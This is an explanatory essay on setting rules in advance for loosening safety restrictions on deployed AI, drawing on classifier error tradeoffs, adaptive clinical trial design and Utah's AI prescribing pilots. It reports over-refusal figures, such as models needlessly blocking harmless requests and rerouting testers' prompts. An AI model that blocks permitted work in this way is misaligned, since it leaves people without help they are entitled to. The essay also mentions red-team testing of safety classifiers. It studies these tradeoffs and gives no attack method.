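# Deciding in advance when safety restrictions on deployed AI may be loosened

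## What restrictions AI systems carry after launch, and how they change

Companies that offer AI models to the public seldom give every user access to everything the models can do. They use filters to prevent misuse, keep some functions from minors, and reserve others for customers whose identity they have checked. In medicine, they may have a doctor review the system's proposals before a patient acts on them. Few of these restrictions stay as they were at launch. A company might loosen a filter meant to stop would-be poisoners after complaints that it also blocks nurses and chemistry students, or tighten it after someone finds a gap.

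If a restriction on a deployed AI system causes complaints, what should have to be true before the company loosens it? Who should set those conditions, and should they do so before launch or after the complaints arrive? These questions are hard mostly because complaints can indicate that a restriction is too strict but provide almost no information about whether it is too loose.

### Terms

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk mitigation" to mean measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. The mitigations relevant to the question above are restrictions on what a deployed system does, whom it serves (an age limit, for example), or what it does without human review.

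Many restrictions depend on a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. A biology classifier might allow a question about how vaccines work and block a request for help growing a pathogen. A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier blocks, such as a nursing student's question about the toxic dose of a painkiller. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful request that it allows, such as a request for working malware, which the model then writes.

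Some false positives are deliberate. A developer may block requests that are probably harmless, such as a routine debugging question that touches on security, so that fewer harmful ones get through. These requests make up the safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave its Claude Fable 5 model a much larger margin than in any earlier launch. Complaints about blocks inside the margin do not show that the filter is broken, since the developer expected to block some harmless requests.

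With a fallback, the system sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, a toxicology question put to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 5. Under trusted access, a company loosens restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. For example, a security researcher who verifies her identity may get help with work that the same model refuses to strangers.

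### Five ways to loosen

The cleanest way to loosen a restriction enforced by a classifier is to replace the classifier with one that blocks fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic did this with its "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and forbid. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original version raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, while its successor refused 0.05% of them in a month of live traffic. Protection also improved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that testers attacked the new system for more than 1,700 hours without finding one method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's.

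An earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), suggests that such gains come from more capable classifiers. Its classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the questions in a fairly easy chemistry test and 26% of those in a much harder one. With resistance to attack held fixed, larger classifiers generally made fewer wrongful blocks. The researchers' interpretation was that the small classifier was not good enough to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

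An easier change is to keep the classifier and loosen its threshold. A classifier typically scores each request on how likely it is to be harmful, and the company picks the score at which blocking starts. If the company raises that score, everything between the old cut-off and the new one goes through, including harmful requests. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced a similar change in January 2025 for the systems that take down posts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff", according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*.

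Meta then published figures for both errors, which few companies do. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) shows that mistaken enforcement in the United States had fallen by half, while the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook (roughly, its share of what people view) had risen from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Bullying also rose slightly, which Meta attributed to a burst of sharing in March. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) shows that mistakes were down by more than 75%, and attributes a rise in violent content to Meta's efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta had by then taken steps to bring the level back down. The threshold alone cannot explain these changes, because Meta had also switched off some error-prone systems and added layers of review.

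In the same announcement, Meta also loosened its rules by narrowing the list of forbidden subjects. Filters that had scanned for any breach of the rules would now scan only for illegal and high-severity content, and Meta would act on other breaches only after a user reported them. On a social network, bystanders can report bad posts, but a chatbot's answer is usually read only by the person who asked for it.

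A developer can loosen restrictions for users it has checked without changing the rules for the general public. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the same request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", may come from a programmer who wants to patch the code or from someone planning to exploit it, so it helps to know who is asking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a tier called Daybreak Blue, which gives approved defenders access to the model GPT-5.6 Sol without the guardrails that otherwise screen cybersecurity requests. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on at that tier. To loosen them, a customer needs approval for a higher tier, Daybreak Red, and must also switch on the looser setting for the request.

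The remaining option is to reduce human review. A doctor who used to approve every prescription an AI system wrote might start reading only a sample of them. Meta has done something similar with moderation, letting language models take posts out of the human review queue when the company is highly confident that the posts break no rules.

Of the five changes, only the better classifier can avoid adding risk, because it can catch harmful requests that the old one missed and so make up for any that it newly lets through. The other four remove a barrier without replacing it. They may remove it where it did little good, and a careful identity check may keep the added risk very small, but checked users can still turn malicious or lose control of their accounts. OpenAI evidently worries about account takeovers, since it requires individuals in its cyber programme to turn on extra account security.

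A new system may reduce one kind of error, needless refusals or unsafe answers, while increasing the other. This happened when OpenAI retrained its model's own refusals on biology. The GPT-5.6 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, shows needless refusals falling from 8.3% with GPT-5.5 to 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while unsafe answers to the most severe prompts rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI called this a slight regression, and it uses separate monitors to catch unsafe answers that the model lets through. But anyone who saw only the refusal figures would have thought the change was purely an improvement. For a later model, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a "Pareto improvement", meaning that the handling of unsafe requests and the rate of needless refusals both got better, which a developer can claim only after measuring both.

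### A million requests

A filter might catch 95% of harmful requests and wrongly block 2% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, it would stop 95 of them and let 5 through, but it would also block about 20,000 harmless requests.

If the company loosens the threshold, the same filter blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests but catches only 85% of harmful ones. These two figures are invented, but loosening a threshold does lower both rates. The last row of the table shows a better classifier that reaches the same 0.5% without the drop in harmful requests caught.

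| Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 2% | about 20,000 | 5 |
| Same filter, looser threshold: catches 85%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | about 5,000 | 15 |
| Better classifier: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | about 5,000 | 5 |

The looser threshold allows 15,000 more harmless requests and 10 more harmful ones, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. Most people would accept that tradeoff if the harmful requests were for spam, but it looks very different if they are for help with a biological weapon. A company that has not decided in advance how many harmless requests it would block to stop one harmful one cannot use the table to choose a threshold.

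The starting figures are plausible. OpenAI reports that the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in its test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. At the lower rate, about 19 of the 100 harmful requests would pass. OpenAI built those tests from hard and borderline cases, so the rates on ordinary traffic may differ. Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.05% would mean only 500 wrongful blocks in the million. That rate is an average, so the same filter may rarely block the general public but block a working chemist every day.

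### Why one error is visible and the other is not

Under the original filter, about 20,000 harmless requests end in a refusal or a weaker answer. The people who sent them notice at once and complain, and some of them are paying customers or have an audience. When Fable 5 came out, several independent testing organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate it because it refused some of their prompts or rerouted them to a weaker model. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate on one benchmark. On a help page about blocked requests, Anthropic writes that user feedback helps guide its work on blocking fewer legitimate ones. That is sensible, but the feedback is one-sided, because people who wanted a harmful answer and got it don't report it.

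If the company checked a random sample of the requests that pass the filter, it would probably not notice that misses, the more dangerous error, had tripled. In the example, about 980,000 requests pass the original filter and 5 of them are harmful, so a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would expect to find 0.05 harmful requests. After the loosening triples the misses, the expected number is 0.15. In both cases the reviewer would most likely find none, even after this fairly laborious check. By contrast, more than 99% of the blocked requests are harmless, and a reviewer would see that within minutes.

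That 99% can also mislead, because it makes the filter seem useless even though the filter is wrong about only 2% of harmless requests. The two percentages have different denominators. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives error rates both ways for its own platforms: about 1 in 10 removals was a mistake, but mistaken removals made up less than 1 in 1,000 of all posts.

Developers therefore estimate misses mainly from test sets in which they already know which requests are harmful. Outsiders can run such tests too. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes one with benign, dual-use (useful for both good and harmful ends) and high-risk biology prompts, which scores a model for answering the benign prompts and refusing the high-risk ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. However, such tests cover only the requests their makers thought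 of, and users keep inventing new ones. Evidence from actual use should fill this gap, but Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring after release as largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised.

### Judgment, pressure and rules

In most cases so far, companies seem to have used their judgment at the time, watching what happened and loosening restrictions when they felt ready. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a small group first access to its Astra model because of concerns about hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". This approach lets companies consider facts that nobody foresaw, but it gives outsiders nothing to check, because almost any result could fit a phrase like "the right calibration".

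Decisions made under pressure are harder to recognise, because the company usually has a respectable reason as well. Zuckerberg justified Meta's changes by the number of innocent posts that its filters took down, and the later figures suggest that the problem was real. But he announced the changes two months after Donald Trump's election victory, and Fortune (2025) reported them alongside the news that Dana White, who had spoken during Trump's victory speech, was joining Meta's board. It is unclear how much each consideration influenced the decision. Pressure can also come from competitors. OpenAI launched its trusted-access pilot partly because it expected other providers' cyber-capable models to be widely available soon. In other cases, pressure leads to tighter restrictions. After the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic brought the model back with a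 stricter classifier, which Anthropic says flags more harmless coding requests.

A pre-specified rule is a rule the company writes before it sees the relevant data, including the measure, the threshold and the action that follows. For the filter in the example, the company might decide to switch to the new classifier once it catches at least 95% of the harmful requests in a fixed test set, and to switch back if that share falls below 93%. In ordinary risk management, Ziosi and colleagues explain, an organisation also sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares the measured risk with them. They find that AI developers apply such thresholds unevenly and often leave no margin for uncertainty.

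A rule is attractive because the company decides how many misses it will tolerate before it knows how strong the complaints will be. However, it must also choose what to measure before it knows which measure will matter. People who run adaptive clinical trials face the same difficulty, and they decide beforehand which changes they may make midway and how large a chance of a false conclusion they will accept.

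## How adaptive clinical trials plan their changes

In an ordinary clinical trial, researchers fix the number of patients, the doses and the method of analysis before the first patient joins. This makes the result easy to interpret, but the researchers can't correct a bad guess partway through. If they expected a drug to shorten an illness by four days and it shortens it by two, they may finish with too few patients to show that it has any effect.

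An adaptive trial lets researchers correct such guesses partway through. The main international text on these trials is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies agree on common standards. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) defines an adaptive design as one that allows planned changes to a trial based on an interim analysis, which is a look at the accumulating data before the trial ends. To count as planned, a change must appear in the protocol, the document that sets out how the trial will run, before the trial starts. If a monitoring committee sees a surprising result and proposes a change that nobody had planned, the researchers may well adopt it, but that does not make the trial adaptive. The definition also excludes changes based entirely on information from outside the trial.

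The E20 guideline still appears to be a draft as of December 2026. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, from the Swiss drug regulator Swissmedic, lists only an annex on good clinical practice as newly final after the council's June 2026 assembly. A GMP Publishing notice on the November assembly mentions a final guideline on the stability of medicines but not E20, though the notice covers only part of what the assembly adopted.

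### What researchers may change

ICH discusses five kinds of change, each with its own way of going wrong.

| What may change | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| When the trial ends | Stop once the benefit is convincing | Too little data on safety, and an exaggerated benefit |
| Number of patients | Recruit more if the effect looks smaller than hoped | More false positives under the usual analysis |
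| Who takes part | Continue only with patients who have a certain genetic marker | The chosen group may only have been lucky |
| Which treatment | Drop one of two doses | An early look may favour the worse dose |
| How patients are assigned | Send more patients to the treatment that is doing better | Changes over time can look like an effect of the treatment |

Changing the odds of assignment during a trial lets more patients get the treatment that seems to work, but it can bias the results if patients who join late are healthier than those who joined early, perhaps because ordinary care has improved. If the new drug does well at first, more of the later, healthier patients will receive it, and it may look effective even if it does nothing. One remedy is to change the odds only once or a few times, and to combine the results from before and after each change using weights the researchers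 chose at the start.

If patients' results vary more than expected, researchers can recalculate how many patients the trial needs without knowing who received the drug. Changing the number because the drug's effect looks smaller than hoped is riskier, because someone has to compare the treatment groups to find that out. In both cases, ICH wants the plan to state the smallest and largest permitted sizes.

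*The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, a guide to reporting adaptive trials, gives the example of a trial of otamixaban, an anti-clotting drug. At an interim analysis, a pre-specified algorithm selected the dose to carry forward. The investigators did not know the algorithm.

ICH wants few changes in trials meant to confirm that a drug works, and it asks for "a clear and compelling justification" of any adaptive design. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports companies' complaint that an adaptive trial seems to need more justification than a fixed one. The complaint has some merit, because a fixed trial that starts from a wrong guess also wastes money and patients' time, yet its sponsor (usually the drug company) doesn't have to defend the choice as thoroughly. But the extra burden should fall mostly on complicated designs.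 According to the draft, a carefully planned early look at the data, reviewed by an independent committee, may add very little uncertainty. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline* also includes a request to recognise newer designs such as platform trials, which test several treatments under one shared protocol.

### Why an extra look at the data is not free

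Researchers usually test a new treatment against the assumption that it does nothing. They calculate a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one they observed if that assumption were true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A treatment that does nothing therefore has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, whether it appears to help or to harm. Concluding that such a treatment works is a type I error.

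The 5% chance of a false positive applies to a single test. Suppose researchers test a useless drug after each fifth of the patients has finished, and plan to stop as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. The probability that the drug looks effective at least once is then about 14%. With ten tests it is about 19%. Five tests on entirely separate data would give about 23%, but the figure is lower here because every test after the first reuses data from earlier patients. If the researchers could keep recruiting and testing forever, they would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

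Each of these tests is ordinary by itself, but together they mislead if researchers are free to stop whenever the results look good. A reader who sees only "p = 0.04" cannot tell whether the researchers tested once or planned ten tests and stopped at the first lucky result, unless a document written before the trial shows how many they planned. Other changes can do as much damage. ICH warns that the type I error can more than double if researchers adjust the number of patients according to the effect seen so far and then analyse the trial in the usual way.

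Early stopping also distorts the estimate of how well a treatment works. Researchers stop early for benefit when the results look extremely good, and extremely good results usually contain some luck. Choosing the dose with the best interim results causes the same bias. If two doses of a drug both lower blood pressure by exactly 5 points, and each interim estimate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 2 points, the larger estimate will average about 6.1 points. Statisticians have methods that reduce or remove this bias in some designs. Under the draft guideline, researchers should use these methods and work out beforehand how large the bias might be.

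### Boundaries for five looks

To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, researchers need a threshold stricter than 5% at each look. Two solutions from the 1970s are still the standard ones to learn. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same strict threshold every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that is almost impossible to reach early on and gets easier as data accumulate.

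The table gives both sets of boundaries for five equally spaced looks. The z-score is the observed difference divided by its standard error. In a trial with only one look, a z-score of 1.96 would be enough.

| Look | Pocock: z-score needed | Pocock: p-value needed | O'Brien–Fleming: z-score needed | O'Brien–Fleming: p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
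| 3 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary gives a very effective drug a good chance of stopping the trial early, but it makes success harder at the final analysis. A trial that runs its full course and finishes with p = 0.03 fails under Pocock's boundary, although it would have succeeded without the earlier looks. It succeeds under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, because the early looks used up so little of the permitted error. The extra looks also mean the trial needs more patients to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. For a 90% chance, the maximum number of patients rises by about 21% with Pocock's boundary and only 3% with O'Brien and Fleming's.

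Another reason to demand strong early results is that a trial that stops early has fewer patients and less follow-up, so it may miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear. ICH notes that the need for safety data can rule out early looks altogether, and often limits them in trials of preventive vaccines. Stopping early is more common when the main outcome is survival, because more patients on the worse treatment may die with every extra month of the trial. Researchers at the MRC Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge begin their comments on the draft by insisting that trials put patients' welfare and high-quality evidence first, two aims that can conflict in a decision to stop early.

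One trial that did stop early tested LCZ696, a drug for heart failure. According to its published summary, quoted in *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, the trial ended at the third interim analysis, after a median follow-up of 27 months, because the drug had crossed the boundary the researchers had set for an overwhelming benefit.

### Spending the permitted error

Both kinds of boundary assume that researchers know how many looks they will take and space them evenly. Real trials seldom keep to such a schedule, because patients join slowly or the committee that reviews the data cannot meet until the following month. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets published a more flexible method, called alpha spending. "Alpha" is the total type I error that a trial allows, usually 5%. The researchers fix a curve that shows how much alpha they may have used by the time any given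 share of the data is in, rather than fixing the dates of the looks.

One common curve behaves much like O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. For a total alpha of 0.05, its formula is

α(t) = 4 × [1 − Φ(2.241 / √t)]

where t is the share of the planned data collected so far and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At the end of the trial t equals 1, and the formula gives 0.05. With five equal looks, the schedule is as follows.

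| Share of data | Total alpha spent | Newly spent at this look | p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 40% | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 60% | 0.0076 | 0.0068 | 0.0074 |
| 80% | 0.0244 | 0.0168 | 0.022 |
| 100% | 0.0500 | 0.0256 | 0.042 |

At later looks, the p-value threshold is somewhat larger than the newly spent alpha. Some useless drugs that would pass at the 60% look have already passed at the 40% look, so they do not add to the total false-positive rate a second time.

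If the second look is delayed from 40% of the data to 50%, the researchers put 0.5 into the formula, which allows a total false-positive risk of 0.0031 by that point. The first look used almost none of this, so the threshold for the second becomes about 0.003 instead of 0.0008. The researchers do not have to redesign the trial, and its overall false-positive risk stays at 5%.

The method works only if the timing of the interim analyses does not depend on the results. Researchers can reschedule an analysis because a committee member is ill. But if they add one because the drug seems to be doing well, they are choosing a moment when chance may favor the drug, and the calculation no longer limits the risk of a false positive.

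For complicated designs, there may be no formula. Statisticians then simulate the trial many times, assuming that the drug does nothing, and count how often it appears to work. ICH suggests that they may need 100,000 or more simulations per scenario to estimate this rate precisely. But nobody can simulate every condition, such as every rate of recovery among untreated patients, so a design that relies on simulation needs more justification than one with a mathematical guarantee.

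### Stopping for harm and stopping for futility

A trial can also stop because a treatment is causing harm. The boundary for harm is usually easier to cross than the boundary for benefit. At the second of five planned analyses, for instance, a committee might need a p-value of 0.0013 to stop for benefit but only 0.05 to stop for harm.

The difference makes sense because stopping for benefit needs more proof than stopping for harm. Stopping for benefit may put a drug on the market for millions of people, so outsiders have to find the evidence convincing. Stopping for harm only ends an experiment, and nobody has to prove an experimental drug is dangerous before they stop giving it to volunteers. A mistaken stop for harm also cannot produce a false claim that the drug works.

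A rule that makes it easy to stop a trial for harm can, however, end the trial of a good drug. If a committee stopped whenever the p-value fell below 0.05 in the direction of harm, the trial of a drug with no effect would be stopped about 7% of the time over five looks at the data. The trial of a drug that helped would be stopped much less often. Most people would accept that risk when the harm is death, but might not when it is a mild rash.

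Researchers may also stop a trial for futility. The drug may be harmless, but the trial has become so unlikely to show a benefit that continuing would waste time and expose patients to a treatment for nothing. Researchers must decide whether their futility rule is binding, which means they have to stop once the results meet it, or non-binding, which means they may continue.

Whether a futility rule is binding affects how statisticians set the threshold for benefit. A futility rule stops some trials of useless drugs that would otherwise have gone on to succeed by luck. If the rule is binding, statisticians can account for this and make the threshold slightly easier to meet. But if the researchers then ignore the rule and continue, some of those trials will succeed by luck, and the type I error rate will be higher than promised. With a non-binding rule, statisticians set the threshold as if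 there were no futility rule, so continuing does not raise the error rate above the promised level.

ICH generally recommends non-binding futility rules, because the decision to stop usually isn't mechanical and may depend on safety or other results besides the main outcome. It takes a similar view of choosing between doses. A trial might plan to keep the more effective dose, then find at the interim analysis that both work about equally well and that the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. It would be foolish to keep the higher dose because the rule covered only effectiveness. The plan should therefore state that researchers may depart from the rule and what could lead them to do so. If the statistics are valid only when researchers follow the rule exactly, the protocol should state that too.

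Even with this flexibility, researchers write down the rule they expect to follow, and they cannot simply ignore the boundary when deciding whether to stop a trial because of benefit. This leaves room for judgment where it can do little statistical damage.

### Showing that something is not much worse

A new treatment may not have to work better than the old one if it is cheaper or easier to take. Doctors want to know that patients will not lose much by switching, so researchers run a non-inferiority trial. Before it starts, they choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they are willing to accept. A company that wants to loosen an AI filter similarly needs to know that misses will not rise by more than it can accept.

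Suppose an old antibiotic cures 80% of patients, and researchers would accept a new one with a cure rate up to 5 percentage points lower. They give each drug to 1,400 patients, and the new one cures 79%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 2 points better to 4 points worse. The new drug passes because even 4 points worse is within the 5-point limit.

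With only 350 patients on each drug and the same cure rates, the interval would run from 5 points better to 7 points worse. The new drug would fail, even though the two drugs' results would not differ significantly. A small trial will often find "no significant difference" because it is small, so that finding does not prove that the drugs are equally good. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers have to collect enough data to rule out a difference that matters.

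The margin has to be set before the results are seen, because a sponsor who already knew that the new drug might be 7 points worse could easily argue that 8 was acceptable. Statistics cannot settle how large the margin should be, since that is a medical judgment about how much loss of benefit patients should tolerate in return for convenience or a lower price. Interim changes also need extra care in non-inferiority trials. ICH notes that recalculating the number of patients, even without looking at the treatment groups separately, can raise the type I error of a non-inferiority trial in cases where the usual analysis would be acceptable for a superiority trial.

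### Who sees the results

A planned threshold offers less protection if the people running the trial can watch the results approach it. Doctors who hear that a drug is doing badly may stop enrolling patients, and patients may drop out or stop taking their pills. The trial could then fail because of the rumour. ICH describes such effects on behaviour as "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". It therefore wants results by treatment group hidden from patients, investigators and the sponsor, even if the groups are labelled only A and B.

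A data monitoring committee, independent of the sponsor, reviews the interim results and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Its members should have no conflicts of interest and no role in running the trial, and at least one should be a statistician with experience of interim monitoring. A separate group of statisticians, preferably also independent of the sponsor, prepares the interim reports for the committee.

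The committee works under a charter that sets out what the reports will contain, how often the members will meet, how they will keep results confidential and how they will reach recommendations. The sponsor should discuss the planned rules with the members before the trial starts, because members who first see a rule when they have to apply it may disagree with it or misunderstand it.

The committee sends its recommendation to designated people at the sponsor who are separate from the trial team. As far as possible, they do not see the data behind it. If the committee recommends adding 200 patients, the sponsor can recruit them without learning how well the drug is working. But if the committee recommends stopping, the sponsor may see the key results, because it has to decide whether to agree.

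Even a change in the size of a trial can reveal the results, because anyone who knows the formula for the new size can work backwards to the effect. ICH suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that each could follow from many results. The exact rule can also go into a confidential appendix to the committee's charter, and hospitals may learn only that the trial still needs more patients. Some of the plan is therefore secret during the trial, but regulators can check it afterwards because the researchers wrote it down beforehand and have to record who had access to which data.

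These procedures don't guarantee that people behave well, and the draft acknowledges that even rigorous ones may fail. It asks researchers to compare results from before and after each change, and to explain why if the drug suddenly seems to work much better after an interim analysis.

Researchers can also make unplanned changes by amending the protocol. Each amendment normally carries a version number, a date, and a list of what changed and why. An ethics committee usually has to approve it before it takes effect. In the United States, the sponsor of a drug trial must also submit significant amendments to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The sponsor can act first and report afterwards if patients are in immediate danger. The date helps outsiders judge whether the results prompted a change, since an amendment made before anyone had seen the results by treatment group cannot be a reaction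 to them.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen and its partner Eisai tested it in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which enrolled about 3,300 patients in total. Patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months. The main measure of success was an 18-point scale of dementia symptoms, on which higher scores are worse.

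The plan included a futility check once about half the patients had had time to finish. Statisticians would calculate each trial's conditional power, which is its chance of succeeding if it continued, given the results so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. The trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. To predict how the remaining patients would do, the statisticians combined the results of the two trials, which was reasonable as long as the drug was working about equally well in each.

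The results met the rule, and Biogen announced on 21 March 2019 that it was stopping both trials. But the analysis had used data only up to 26 December 2018, when 1,748 patients had had time to finish. By the time the trials stopped, 2,066 had, and the fuller data changed the result for one trial, EMERGE. Patients on the high dose in that trial declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, which was 22% less (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined by 0.03 points more. In October 2019 Biogen announced that it would ask for approval after all.

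Biogen attributed the difference between the trials to the dose. A 2017 amendment had allowed patients with a gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's to receive the full high dose, which the original protocol had denied them because of side effects in the brain. ENGAGE had started slightly earlier, so more of its patients had joined under the old rules. The explanation is plausible, and the amendment came well before the futility analysis, but Biogen offered the explanation only after seeing the difference.

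In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE, considered without ENGAGE, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. It also asked whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness once they took everything else into account. None voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which is allowed when a drug changes something that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA relied on the drug's removal of amyloid. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024, before completing the further trial the FDA had required.

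The case gives considerable support to opponents of preset rules. The futility rule was based on the assumption that the two trials would have similar results, but their results differed. If the statisticians had predicted each trial's outcome from its own data, the high dose in EMERGE would have passed the 20% threshold. Stopping early also meant a permanent loss of data, because many patients never completed the 18 months. A better rule would have required the statisticians to check whether the trials agreed and, if they did not, to calculate each trial's chance of success separately. Under a non-binding rule, the sponsor could also have continued without raising the type I error rate.

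The events that followed support preset rules more than they count against them. Drug companies often run two trials so that one can confirm the other. If a drug does nothing, the chance that both trials will show a significant benefit by luck is about 1 in 1,600, while the chance that at least one will is about 1 in 20. EMERGE's result was stronger than the threshold for significance required, but a useless drug would still have about a 1.2% chance of producing a result that good in at least one of the two trials. Anyone who accepts the better trial and explains away the worse one is therefore using a much weaker test than the original pair provided. Biogen could have avoided part of this problem by specifying in 2017, when it changed the dose, that it would separately analyse patients who joined after the change, which would have made the same finding a confirmed prediction.

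The FDA also changed its basis for approval. The protocols had defined success by the dementia scale, and FDA officials said at the advisers' meeting that they were not using amyloid as a substitute for it. Seven months later, the agency approved the drug based on amyloid.

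## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: human review that shrinks after set numbers of patients

In October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments to adults in Utah who had not visited a doctor. Doctors check all of its prescriptions at first and fewer later. The company and the state agreed on this plan before the first patient signed up, much as researchers plan the changes to an adaptive trial before it starts.

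Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. The state's Office of AI Policy can waive such a rule for one company, for a limited time, if the agency that enforces it agrees. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives one company, Nolla, a waiver for 12 months from the day it makes its AI system available. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It also has "hard stops" that make it turn patients away or pass their cases to a doctor if, for example, they are minors, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

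### Counts and criteria

A pilot can move to its next stage after a set number of patients or after its results meet a set standard. A patient count determines how much data the company must collect, but it doesn't require good results. If the only rule is that full review ends after 100 patients, the next stage would begin even if doctors had rejected 30 of the first 100 prescriptions.

In the Nolla pilot, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample, according to the news report *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) adds that the reviews for patients 101 to 500 take place daily.

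Under the criteria the state describes, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after the AI and the physicians have agreed at least 95% of the time, with no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases". The Utah Office of AI Policy writes that pilots leave full supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a company that misses a benchmark does not advance.

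These accounts are hard to reconcile, since a stage that ends at 100 patients is unlikely to produce hundreds of cases. If the state's account is right, Nolla has to meet a criterion as well as reach a set number. But the state's description also covers a physical therapy pilot, so it may be a general model that differs in detail from Nolla's schedule. The signed agreement binds Nolla to the testing and oversight methods in its attached proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment.

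Utah's first prescribing pilot relied much more on counts. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a human clinician has already written. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists several measures for the first phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them. Doctronic still needed the state's approval to leave that phase, so reaching the count did not automatically loosen the restriction, but outsiders could not tell what result would have led the state to refuse.

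| | Nolla, as reported in the press | Nolla, as the state describes it | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 100 patients | Every prescription, by two physicians | First 250 patients |
| Review afterwards | Daily, up to the 500th patient | Weekly | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients |
| Long-term review | Weekly sample | Monthly sample of at least 10% | Monthly sample of 5–10% |
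| Condition for moving on | A count | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | A count, measures without thresholds, and state approval |

The state later tightened Doctronic's first phase. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medications must reach 250 separately. The change was sensible because the AI could renew around 190 different drugs. If 2% of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners, physicians would have checked only five of them before the AI began renewing blood thinners by itself.

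### What a run without errors proves

Suppose physicians check Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no errors. A system that gets 1% of its prescriptions wrong would still have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of a perfect record in this first stage.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean record. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 cases without an error, the 95% upper limit is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. If physicians find exactly one error in the first 100 cases, the limit is about 4.7%.

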